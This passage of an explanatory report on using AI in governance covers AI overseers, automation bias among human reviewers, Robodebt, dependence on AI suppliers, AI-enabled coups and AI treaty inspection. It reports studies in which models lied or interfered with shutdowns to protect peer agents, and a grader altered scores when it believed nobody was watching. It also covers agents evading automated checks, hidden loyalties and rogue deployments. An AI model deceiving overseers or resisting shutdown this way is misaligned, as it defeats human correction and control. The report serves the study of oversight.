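An overseer could also recognise a fault and not report it. In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that AI models sometimes disobey instructions in order to keep another model running. According to *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026), the models worked for an invented company, OpenBrain, on tasks that would lead to the shutdown of another AI agent if they followed orders. Nobody asked the models to protect that agent, and they only had information about their past dealings with it.

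*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, tried in some form to protect another AI agent from being shut down. Some gave false answers, and some interfered with the shutdown. The behaviour occurred even when the other agent had been uncooperative, but was more common when it had been helpful, with rates of up to 99%.

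In the case most relevant to oversight, one model had to grade another's work. According to Fortune (2026), the grader sometimes pretended to grade accurately when it believed people were monitoring it, and altered the scores when it believed they weren't. A developer that checked its overseer only in supervised tests would have missed the altered scores.

The 99% figure is a maximum, not an average, and the researchers designed the situations to put orders in conflict with another model's survival. The results therefore don't measure how often a company's monitor would protect an agent in ordinary work. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may behave better or worse.

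Testers could check whether an overseer protects other models by having it grade the same transcripts twice, once when told that a low grade would lead to the other model's shutdown and once when told that it would have no consequences. A blind spot would affect both sets of grades equally, so higher grades in the shutdown version would suggest protection. Testers could then repeat the comparison with and without signs that people are watching. As a precaution, developers could avoid telling an overseer what will happen to the models it grades, although it might work this out from other documents.

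### An overseer with aims of its own

A misaligned overseer is the hardest of the four to detect, because its aim might have nothing to do with the model it checks. Training could have produced that aim by accident, or a person could have planted it. In the first half of 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. If a company builds its monitor from one of these models, the same doubt applies to the monitor.

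The pattern of an overseer's misses might reveal that it is missing faults on purpose. An overseer that is merely limited should miss difficult faults more often than easy ones. If it finds subtle bugs but repeatedly overlooks obvious attempts to gain access to a system, testers have reason to suspect that it isn't trying. This would work only if the overseer were careless enough to leave such a pattern. Ordinary alignment tests failed to distinguish Hacker-Opus, which Anthropic deliberately made misaligned, from the company's normal models, so passing them is weak evidence that an overseer is aligned.

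Developers can limit the damage without knowing whether the overseer is misaligned. They can prevent it from changing the records it reads and have people check a random sample of the cases it cleared. If the overseer can't predict which cases people will check, it risks being caught every time it hides something.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Developers also use AI to assess themselves. In its R&D Automation Index, Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, based on ratings made by Claude models. The rating scale comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and AL4 is the level Anthropic calls "leads". More than 90% of the measured work was rated AL3 or above.

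The 26% estimate of the share that Claude led depends heavily on where the grader puts the boundary between AL3 and AL4. If the grader wrongly rated one in ten of the AL3 tasks as AL4, the true share would be about 19%. The grader can easily make this mistake when working from work records, because a researcher who redirects Claude in conversation with a colleague may leave no trace in Slack.

However, a constant tendency to overrate Claude can't explain the whole rise. The February figure was below 1%, so if Anthropic graded both months the same way, the grader wrongly rated almost no tasks as "leads" in February. Claude's share has very probably grown a lot, even if 26% is too high.

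The index could also be too low. If a law tied restrictions to it, as with the triggers used in bank supervision, a grader that protected other models might underrate them. Anthropic also has incentives in both directions. It was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and a high figure might impress investors, while a low one might reassure regulators.

People haven't assessed themselves more reliably, so replacing Claude with employees would exchange one source of bias for another. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Infobae reports that METR gave the polls little weight because staff answered with little effort and one person's gain in speed doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Yet METR also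 concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to have embedded evaluators monitor such figures. These evaluators could regrade a random sample of the 15,000 tasks without seeing Claude's grades. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate, to within about 4 percentage points, the share of tasks that Claude led. One person could regrade that many in ten weeks, at an hour per task.

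Other measures need no AI grader. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers divide their time, how much of a company's research spending goes to capital, and how often AI systems subvert the work. Accounts and timesheets are harder for a model to misjudge, but they measure automation less directly, since spending on computers might rise for other reasons.

### Can people and AI cover for each other?

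In *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, Gooen proposes addressing shared weaknesses by combining AI with people. He argues that each fails in predictable ways, and that only a small set of strategies could defeat both. Some evidence suggests that their weaknesses differ. In the study of 25 models, AI judges' ratings of an answer's wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents also made less effort to avoid people than to avoid automated checks, which suggests that hiding from people differs from hiding from automated checks.

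How well an AI overseer and a human reviewer work together depends on how the developer arranges their reviews. Suppose the AI misses 10% of faults and the person misses 30%, and their misses are unrelated. If both review everything and either can flag a fault, only 3% of faults get through. But people can't read everything, so companies usually show them only what the AI has flagged. The 10% that the AI misses then never reach the person, who also wrongly dismisses 30% of the rest. In total, 37% of faults get through, which is worse than relying on the AI's flags alone, though the person is still useful for dismissing false alarms.

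Gooen's argument is also weaker against an opponent that can search for the few strategies that work. If one strategy in 100 fools both reviewers, an agent that tries 100 unrelated strategies has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does. Failed attempts might alert somebody first, but in June 2026 an alert about OpenAI's agents did not lead staff to stop the test.

People and AI may also have more weaknesses in common than Gooen expects. Goel and colleagues note that some biases of AI judges also appear in human annotators. And if a person relies on the AI's explanation of the code, a convincing but false explanation can make both checks fail. Gooen recognises that AI tools could make people overconfident, and calls for independent auditors whose job is to try to break the system. His argument is plausible for accidental faults that people and AI examine separately, but it gives much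 less assurance against a capable agent trying to deceive them.

### Choosing and testing overseers

Using overseers from different developers should help most when the flaw comes from one company's training. A rival's monitor would be less likely to share the agents' hidden aim or favour their style. It would help less with ordinary mistakes, judging by the small effect of the developer in Kim and colleagues' data. If a different developer's overseer reduced r from 0.5 to 0.4, joint misses would fall only from 5.5% to 4.6%. Few companies would let a competitor's model read their unreleased research, but they could instead run a downloadable model on their own computers or let an outside evaluator choose and run the overseer.

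The developer's name is therefore a poor guide to how different two overseers are. Seeded faults, like those Apollo planted to test the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, are a better guide because testers can count the faults that both overseers miss. If testers plant 200 faults and each overseer misses 20, the two would share about 2 misses if their errors were independent. If they shared 11, r would be 0.5.

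Without planted faults, agreement between similar overseers can be very misleading. Suppose a program has 1,000 real faults, and two overseers each find 900, of which 855 are the same. The second overseer found 95% of what the first found, so a tester who assumed that they found faults independently would conclude that the second had found 95% of all the faults, and that the total was about 947. The two found 945 between them, so the tester would think that only about 2 remained, when 55 do.

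However, testers can only plant faults they can imagine, and an overseer might recognise artificial ones. Adapting faults from real incidents would reduce both problems. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge against known answers for each model it grades, so testers would have to repeat the work whenever the developer replaced the judge or the model.

The older models that Brundage would use as overseers are better understood than new ones and also have different knowledge. When Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, the larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. The gains were greater when the larger and smaller models' mistakes differed more.

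But an older model may be too weak to follow what a new one is doing. METR (2026) had one model flag agents that were pursuing a second task besides the one they had been given, and found that its accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. An older overseer might also raise false alarms about good work, just as Kim and colleagues' judges marked down models more accurate than themselves. Being older also doesn't make a model trustworthy. Claude Opus 4.5, which would be a natural choice to oversee Opus 5.5, was one of the eight models that protected other models.

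Checks that don't use AI avoid the shared blind spots. An ordinary program can record every connection an agent makes to the internet, whatever the agent writes about it, as long as the agent can't alter the record. An examiner can run suspicious code in an isolated copy of a network and see what it damages. Goel and colleagues recommend formal consistency checks for AI judges. For instance, a tester could have an overseer rate two versions of a transcript that differ only in irrelevant details. If the ratings differ, the tester knows that at least one is wrong, even without knowing the right answer.

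Such checks work only for questions that somebody can state precisely. They can show whether an agent reached the internet, but not whether its explanation was honest or its safety research was sound. If a developer has its AI agents write the checks, the same blind spots could return.

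## Human reviewers, and dependence on the companies that supply the AI

Most plans for AI-assisted governance keep a person who must approve what the AI system recommends. Her approval is a real check only if she could find a mistake and act on it. For that she needs four things:

- time to examine the case itself as well as the recommendation
- evidence that doesn't come from the AI system
- enough competence to recognise a mistake
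- authority to refuse, without a penalty for using it

Even a little extra effort can make human reviewers less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took more effort.

The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It does not explicitly require organisations to give these people time or independent evidence. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, also point out that the company that makes the system must design it so that people can oversee it, but the organisation using it has no clear duty to put those oversight measures into practice. The EU has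 postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Two approvals

Suppose a regulator lets only approved security companies use the model that writes attacks on software. An AI system reads each application and recommends a decision. One company says it will test three networks it owns, and the AI system recommends approval.

In a well-run office, the official has three hours for the case. She reads the application and writes down a provisional answer before she opens the AI system's recommendation. Then she looks up the three networks in a public register, which the AI system hadn't consulted, and finds that one belongs to a water company. She has worked in network security and knows that testing it without the owner's consent would be an attack, so she refuses the application. Her manager may ask for her reasons, but refusals don't count against her. The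 regulator then rechecks other applications in which the AI system took the applicant's word about ownership.

In a badly run office, the official has 120 applications a day, or four minutes for each. Her screen shows only the AI system's summary, which lists all three networks as the applicant's own. She has no training in networks. Approving takes one click, while refusing takes a page of explanation and puts her behind her target. She approves, and the file records that a person reviewed the application. In one respect this is worse than having no reviewer, because other officials may trust her signature and not check the application themselves.

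Reviewing each of the 120 applications properly, at three hours each, would take 45 officials. A regulator that can't afford that many could fully review the riskiest applications and a random sample of the others. The AI system would be deciding the rest, and the regulator should record them as its decisions.

### How well people catch an AI system's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having evidence that should raise doubts about it. The AI Act expects reviewers to stay aware of this tendency, but awareness may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered advice, and the other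 half could consult advice with serious errors planted in three cases. About 70% consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians offered the unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and those offered the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it reduced automation bias, only that it didn't eliminate it.

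References can make bad advice more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 skin-disease questions each, first alone and then with an answer and sources from an AI assistant called CORA. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When CORA was wrong and none of its sources seemed to support its answer, physicians who had been right kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When a source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the harder questions may have had more misleading sources. Even so, a regulator shouldn't count an AI system's footnotes as independent evidence, just as it shouldn't count an agent's explanation of its own code.

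The physicians might have done better by always accepting CORA's answer. On the 192 questions for which Chanda and colleagues had three physicians' ratings, CORA alone was right nearly 88% of the time. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial from the same year in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly beat the AI system alone. Adding a person to a good AI system therefore doesn't necessarily reduce mistakes.

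Breast screening provides the best evidence that people and AI can work well together. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more when it marks a spot that a radiologist can quickly inspect than when it offers a finished diagnosis. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, AI tools that point an inspector to particular lines in a log would be more useful than tools that rate a whole model as safe.

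Human reviewers may stop looking where the AI system has marked nothing. In a study of ten British cancer-screening readers, the median detection rate for cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many such cases.

Experts working on familiar tasks seem less vulnerable to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the bias was much weaker in studies where specialists did something like their real job than in studies where online workers judged matters they had no stake in. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries on a target-identification task. The cadets relied on the algorithm's advice more sensibly, but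 the comparison can't show whether this was due to their training or to the kind of person who becomes a cadet.

Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious would therefore prevent some mistakes but cause others.

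A better aim is to make reviewers more suspicious when the AI is more likely to be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a red, amber or green light for each piece of advice. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the lights came from three other AI models. If those models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light would make the wrong advice more persuasive.

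### Loss of skill

A competent reviewer may lose her skill if AI does most of her work. The most direct evidence comes from a study of four Polish centres where doctors examine the bowel for growths that can become cancer. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they still did without AI. The study covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 examinations, but it had no control group, so a change in the patients could explain part of the fall.

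Randomised experiments have found similar effects within minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants GPT-5 for a set of fraction problems and then removed it without warning. These participants solved 57% of the next three problems, while people who had worked without AI throughout solved 74%. The way the researchers excluded weak participants probably exaggerated this gap. They corrected this in a second experiment with 585 people, where the figures were 71% and 77%. The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who said they had asked for hints, though participants chose how to use the AI.

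Results from other experiments conflict. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares two studies. In one, software engineers who learned a new tool with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In the other, a study of 211 people, access to AI raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of that gain lasted at least a week. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm to performance immediately after people lost access to AI, and a modest benefit for the less educated.

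All of these studies cover minutes, weeks or months, but a regulator needs to know what happens to an inspector's skills over years. It also can't judge how well she would work without AI from her work with it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, people did better with AI than they later did without it. A regulator could have inspectors do perhaps one case in ten unaided and compare the results from year to year. This would keep them in practice and show whether they could still work if the AI system failed.

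### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Governments have made serious mistakes with much simpler automation. Australia used its Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The software took each person's yearly income from the tax office and divided it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second. The software would treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and calculate a debt she didn't owe.

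Officials used to ask employers for payslips in such cases. Under Robodebt, the woman had to find old payslips herself and disprove the debt. The agency went from about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week, far more than its staff could have checked. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this use of averages didn't fit the law, and from 2017 a tribunal ruled against individual debts. The agency didn't appeal, so the rulings stayed unpublished and the scheme continued. In total, the government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

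The Netherlands did use human reviewers. From 2013 its tax authority used a self-learning model to give applications for childcare benefit a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International found that the officials got no information about why a family had scored highly. Foreign nationality raised the score. Officials made families repay whole years of benefit over small mistakes, and the courts upheld this strict reading of the law until 2019. This treatment harmed tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

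Much of this would apply to AI. The Dutch officials had a score but no independent evidence, and Australia made citizens do checks the state had stopped doing. In both countries the people harmed noticed the mistakes long before the institution admitted them, so an agency that uses AI should publish appeal rulings, count successful appeals, and suspend the system when they pass a set level.

Robodebt applied the same wrong formula to everyone, so a lawyer could identify the fault by reading the formula. A language model may instead make a different mistake in each case and give a plausible reason for it, which would make a common fault harder to prove. But a good AI system might have noticed that the woman's wages stopped in June and asked for her payslips.

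Australia has since had a case of AI errors in official work, also involving welfare. In 2025 its employment department published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the software that automatically penalises jobseekers. The report cost about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that it cited works that didn't exist and contained an invented quotation from a judgment about Robodebt. Deloitte corrected the report in October, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and refunded part of the fee. The department said the recommendations still stood.

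Rudge became suspicious because the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. Neither Deloitte nor the department had caught the errors before publication, although anyone could have found them by looking up the references. Reviewers may have assumed that somebody else had checked them.

### Buying AI from the companies you regulate

Even a good reviewer depends on whoever supplies her tools. Regulators of frontier AI are unusual in that their best tools come from the companies they regulate. This makes the dependence on suppliers that Vaintrob warns about especially dangerous. If a regulator uses a developer's model to search that developer's incident logs, four things could go wrong.

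A developer that supplies AI to a government office could withdraw access, raise the price or withhold its newest model, as Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute. Even without a threat, an official who knows her office can't work without the model may hesitate before fining its maker.

The developer could also change the model without telling the regulator. If an update made the model slightly more lenient, companies examined before and after it would face different standards. The regulator's questions could also reveal its suspicions to the developer. Forty queries about one training run could warn the developer of an investigation weeks before the formal request arrives. Finally, the advice could be biased. Some AI judges already favour models similar to themselves, so a model might play down its maker's incidents even if nobody had trained it to.

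| Remedy | Withdrawal | Silent changes | Confidentiality | Biased advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Helps if staff have practised switching | Differences between models may reveal a change | Worse, since more companies see the material | Helps unless the models share the bias |
| Open-weight model on the regulator's computers | Solved for that version | Solved | Mostly solved | Bias remains, but staff can test for it freely |
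| Model built and run by the state | Solved, if funding lasts | The state controls changes | Solved as far as companies are concerned | May favour the government instead |
| Contract terms | Can require notice and a transition period | Can require notice and access to the old version | Can forbid storing or reading queries, but this is hard to verify | Little help |

An open-weight model, which anyone can download, is probably the best choice for confidential investigations. It may be weaker than the best closed models, but searching logs doesn't always require the strongest model. Assessing a new frontier model might require it. For that work, the regulator could use closed models from at least two suppliers and never rely on a company's own model to judge that company. A state-built model would give the regulator the most independence, but building it would require many of the specialists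 governments already struggle to hire.

Contracts are cheap, and they work best when the regulator can detect a breach. The regulator could detect unannounced changes to the model, for instance, by regularly rerunning 300 old cases mixed in with its ordinary work. If an update altered 1% of the model's verdicts, the test would have a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. Staff would first have to measure how much the verdicts vary without any update. A breach of confidentiality would be much harder to notice.

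All four remedies need technical staff who can compare products, run tests and maintain systems.

### AI that removes the need for officials' cooperation

A government that controls its own AI depends less on companies, but its leaders may also depend less on other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought, argues that this could let a few people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy.

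Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their orders. Those people can refuse, delay or tell the press, and a leader who expects refusals may not give the order. AI systems that could do the same jobs might obey one person in everything. Each official they replaced would be one fewer person who could refuse, and strikes would lose their force because the leader would no longer need the strikers. The leader could eventually replace his own supporters as well.

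In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they prioritize his instructions, with minimal checks on legality. Such systems could also enforce laws selectively against his opponents, which governments often lack the staff to do. The danger would be greatest in the armed forces and in bodies meant to limit a leader's power, such as electoral commissions. A leader might not need to automate a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units did not intervene.

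Forethought describes two more dangers. An AI system could have a secret loyalty, for example to the head of the company that built it, and pass this loyalty on to systems it helps build. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it for hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Dependence on one supplier would make both dangers worse. If most officers took advice from the same AI system, whoever controlled it could tell them all at the same time that a coup already had the army's support.

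One objection, which Forethought acknowledges, is that the scenarios need AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the report appeared. Another, which it also accepts, is that AI systems won't be blindly loyal by default, since there will be pressure to make them obey the law. A third is that slow government adoption gives more time to prepare, though a war or another emergency could end the delay quickly.

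Robodebt also suggests that human officials are a weaker safeguard than the argument implies, since they ran an unlawful scheme for four years despite legal warnings. But collecting doubtful debts is a much smaller step for an official than helping to overthrow a government, and a coup requires many people to cooperate at the same time. Human reluctance could therefore fail often in everyday administration and still prevent coups.

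A leader might also remove any safeguards before trying to seize power. Forethought replies that he couldn't remove all of them alone, because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and that many people would try to seize power only if they saw an easy chance. The first reply implies that dependence on private companies, which weakens a regulator, would also restrain a president, and that a state that built all its own AI would lose this restraint.

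A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the report, raises a further danger. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and couldn't easily use people to control it. If the AI was misaligned, it might take power for itself.

Forethought's main safeguards are rules for how AI systems behave, technical measures to enforce them, and a wider distribution of control:

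- AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties, and government AI shouldn't serve partisan interests.
- Independent experts should audit models for secret loyalties, including the data and code that developers used to train them.
- No single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could need approval from several senior officials.
- Armed forces should use AI from several independent developers.
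- Legislatures should have enough technical staff to oversee both the developers and the government's own use of AI, which they might also have to approve.

The rule about following the law is hard to apply in a constitutional crisis, when courts and the president may disagree about what is legal. An AI system that refused an order would then be taking a side. Military leaders may not want systems that can refuse orders at all. Audits might also miss a loyalty that a developer has hidden in its AI system, if the developer has much better AI than the auditors.

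Dividing control among several people and suppliers doesn't require anyone to detect a hidden loyalty or settle a constitutional dispute. It would fail if the suppliers had all used the same company's AI to build their systems, since those systems could then share a flaw or a loyalty. Governments could also keep people in the posts where refusal matters most, such as those responsible for certifying an election or ordering troops into a capital, even after AI could do the work more cheaply.

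## AI as inspector between states and mediator among citizens

Two rival states might both want to limit dangerous AI training, but neither will let the other's inspectors see its secrets. Citizens who disagree about immigration may have more in common than they realise, but few of them talk to each other to find out. An AI system could act as a go-between in both cases. Each party would give it information in private, and it would return only the type of answer they had all agreed on beforehand, which would be a yes or no for the states and a shared statement for the citizens. The parties would have to trust the system instead of each other.

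### A model that reads secrets and forgets them

Cryptographers have long studied a simple version of the states' problem, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much money they have. Encryption can solve this because the question only compares two numbers. But encryption can't practically settle whether a training run was meant to make a model better at hacking, because somebody has to read and interpret the records.

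*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving such questions to an AI model. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, what it may read and what it may answer. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores private data unsafely, and the company wants to protect its trade secrets. The model reads the company's code and database and can answer only "YES" or "NO".

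This requires a model that is good enough at the task and keeps no memory of what it reads. The parties must also be able to verify that information leaves only by the agreed route. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that engineers could only partly meet these conditions in early 2025. The guarantee is also weaker than encryption's, because it rests on evidence about how a model behaves rather than on a mathematical proof.

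A state could learn a lot about a rival by asking an AI inspector many yes-or-no questions, even if each answer reveals little. Twenty well-chosen questions are enough to identify one item among a million. For example, the state could work out the size of a rival's training run by asking whether the run exceeded one threshold after another. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone may ask them.

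### Inspecting a training run

Suppose two states agree that neither will use more than a set amount of computing power on any training run meant to make a model better at cyberattacks. An inspection could go like this:

1. Meters in each state's data centres record how much computing every job uses. They also store a digital fingerprint of the job's code, data and logs, which would no longer match if anyone altered the files.
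2. Inspectors from the other state choose some of the jobs that used more computing than the limit.
3. The inspected state brings the records of those jobs to a sealed facility that both states have examined. A program checks them against the fingerprints.
4. The agreed model reads the records, judges what each run was for, and reports only "within the limit" or "not".
5. Both delegations see the answer at the same moment. Staff then wipe the machine and cut its power before the next case.
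6. If the answer is "not", the states begin talks. They don't treat it as proof of a violation.

The model only judges the purpose of a run, while ordinary programs do the counting and matching. Shumailov and colleagues' own test supports this division. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, to check whether the points of a network were coloured so that no two linked points shared a colour. It recognised only 14% of the correct solutions. An inspector with that error rate would accuse most of the states that kept the agreement. Models were more often able to write a correct program for the same check. Current models are much stronger, but ordinary programs are still better suited to exact checks.

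Before the first inspection, both states would have to verify four things.

| | How a state could cheat | What both could check | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Plant a hidden trigger that makes it answer "within the limit" | Its training data, its answers on staged violations, and the fingerprint of the copy in use | Whether it has a trigger that only its maker knows |
| Hardware | Add a hidden memory or transmitter | X-ray images of the chips against the blueprints; a room that blocks radio signals | Very small alterations, and leaks through timing or power use |
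| Inputs | Leave out records, or write misleading ones | Fingerprints, electricity use and satellite images | Whether there are data centres nobody has declared |
| Output channel | Hide secrets in the wording or timing of an answer | That the system allows only two answers, released at a fixed time | How much the answers reveal together |

The hardware may be the hardest part to agree on. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working prototype that runs language models inside a protected part of a chip, which can prove to outsiders which code it is running. In three applications, the prototype leaked almost none of the sensitive information it read. But its users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia, and Duddu and He did not address attacks that infer secrets from timing or power use. Two hospitals might accept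 those terms, but China would be unlikely to accept an American company's assurance that an American chip is secure.

Running the whole model under encryption would remove the need to trust the manufacturer, but Duddu and He cite reported times of hundreds of seconds per token. Even at 100 seconds per token, 10,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer would take more than eleven days.

Giving both states a copy of the model to examine also lets each state privately search for wording that fools the model and then put that wording in its own records. The states could examine ten models and pick one at random on the day of the inspection, so that a cheat would have to fool all ten. This would help less if the models shared weaknesses, as models often do.

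Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are fairly optimistic about inspection in general. One of their schemes has the same two parts as the example: special hardware in data centres, and a jointly verified data centre that can process confidential records. They judged that states could not verify rules about computing in data centres in 2025, but could after about five years of serious effort. In making this estimate, they deliberately chose difficult assumptions, for example that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many small data centres, which inspectors would then have to cover too.

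Better verification can make new agreements possible. Harack and colleagues cite the late Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles helped lead to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. But their five-year timeline starts only once governments make the effort, and AI could change a lot in that time.

### Who would run the inspections

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, covers five tasks for international cooperation: building scientific consensus, setting standards, auditing, verification, and giving states reasons to join. An AI inspector could help with auditing and verification, but people would first have to agree on a standard for it to apply. The review also proposes a treaty under which any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would face strict oversight. An international network of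 AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models, their security and their developers' risk management.

Such a network could use experts whom governments already employ, but it would inherit the institutes' weaknesses. Other states would have little reason to rely on the UK's institute, because developers can refuse it access to a model, or on the American one, because it can't publish its assessments.

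The other common model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear technology to military use. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews the agency's methods for lessons that could apply to AI verification. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium because they are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than data or algorithms. However, the same chips can train a medical model one week and a hacking model the next. Counting them wouldn't show what a state had used them for, so inspectors would need some way to read records of their use.

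Two states could also inspect each other without an international body, as the US and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. This would be simpler for the US and China. However, China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

### The US-China dialogue

By late November 2026, the US and China had announced nothing that would need an AI inspector. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. They scheduled the next talks for November, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the White House gave no date for opening the channel, and it remained unclear which incidents would qualify or what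 each side would disclose.

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This could help make verification possible, since states that can't agree on how to test a model are unlikely to agree on a model to inspect them.

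Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He left the scope unclear, referring at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to major operations. The Chinese state news agency gave a more general account, reporting that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

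Such a promise would also be very hard to verify. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying detailed rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and still only "limited" after five years of work. A missile looks the same from outside whether a person or a program chose its target, and armed forces won't readily let a rival examine the software.

The incident channel could be useful sooner. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. The FRONTIER Act, which would require such reports in the US, was only a bill. Even with a reporting law, warnings might be slow, since OpenAI took more than a week to connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face.

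Competition may limit the dialogue. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reported. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

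### How the Habermas Machine works

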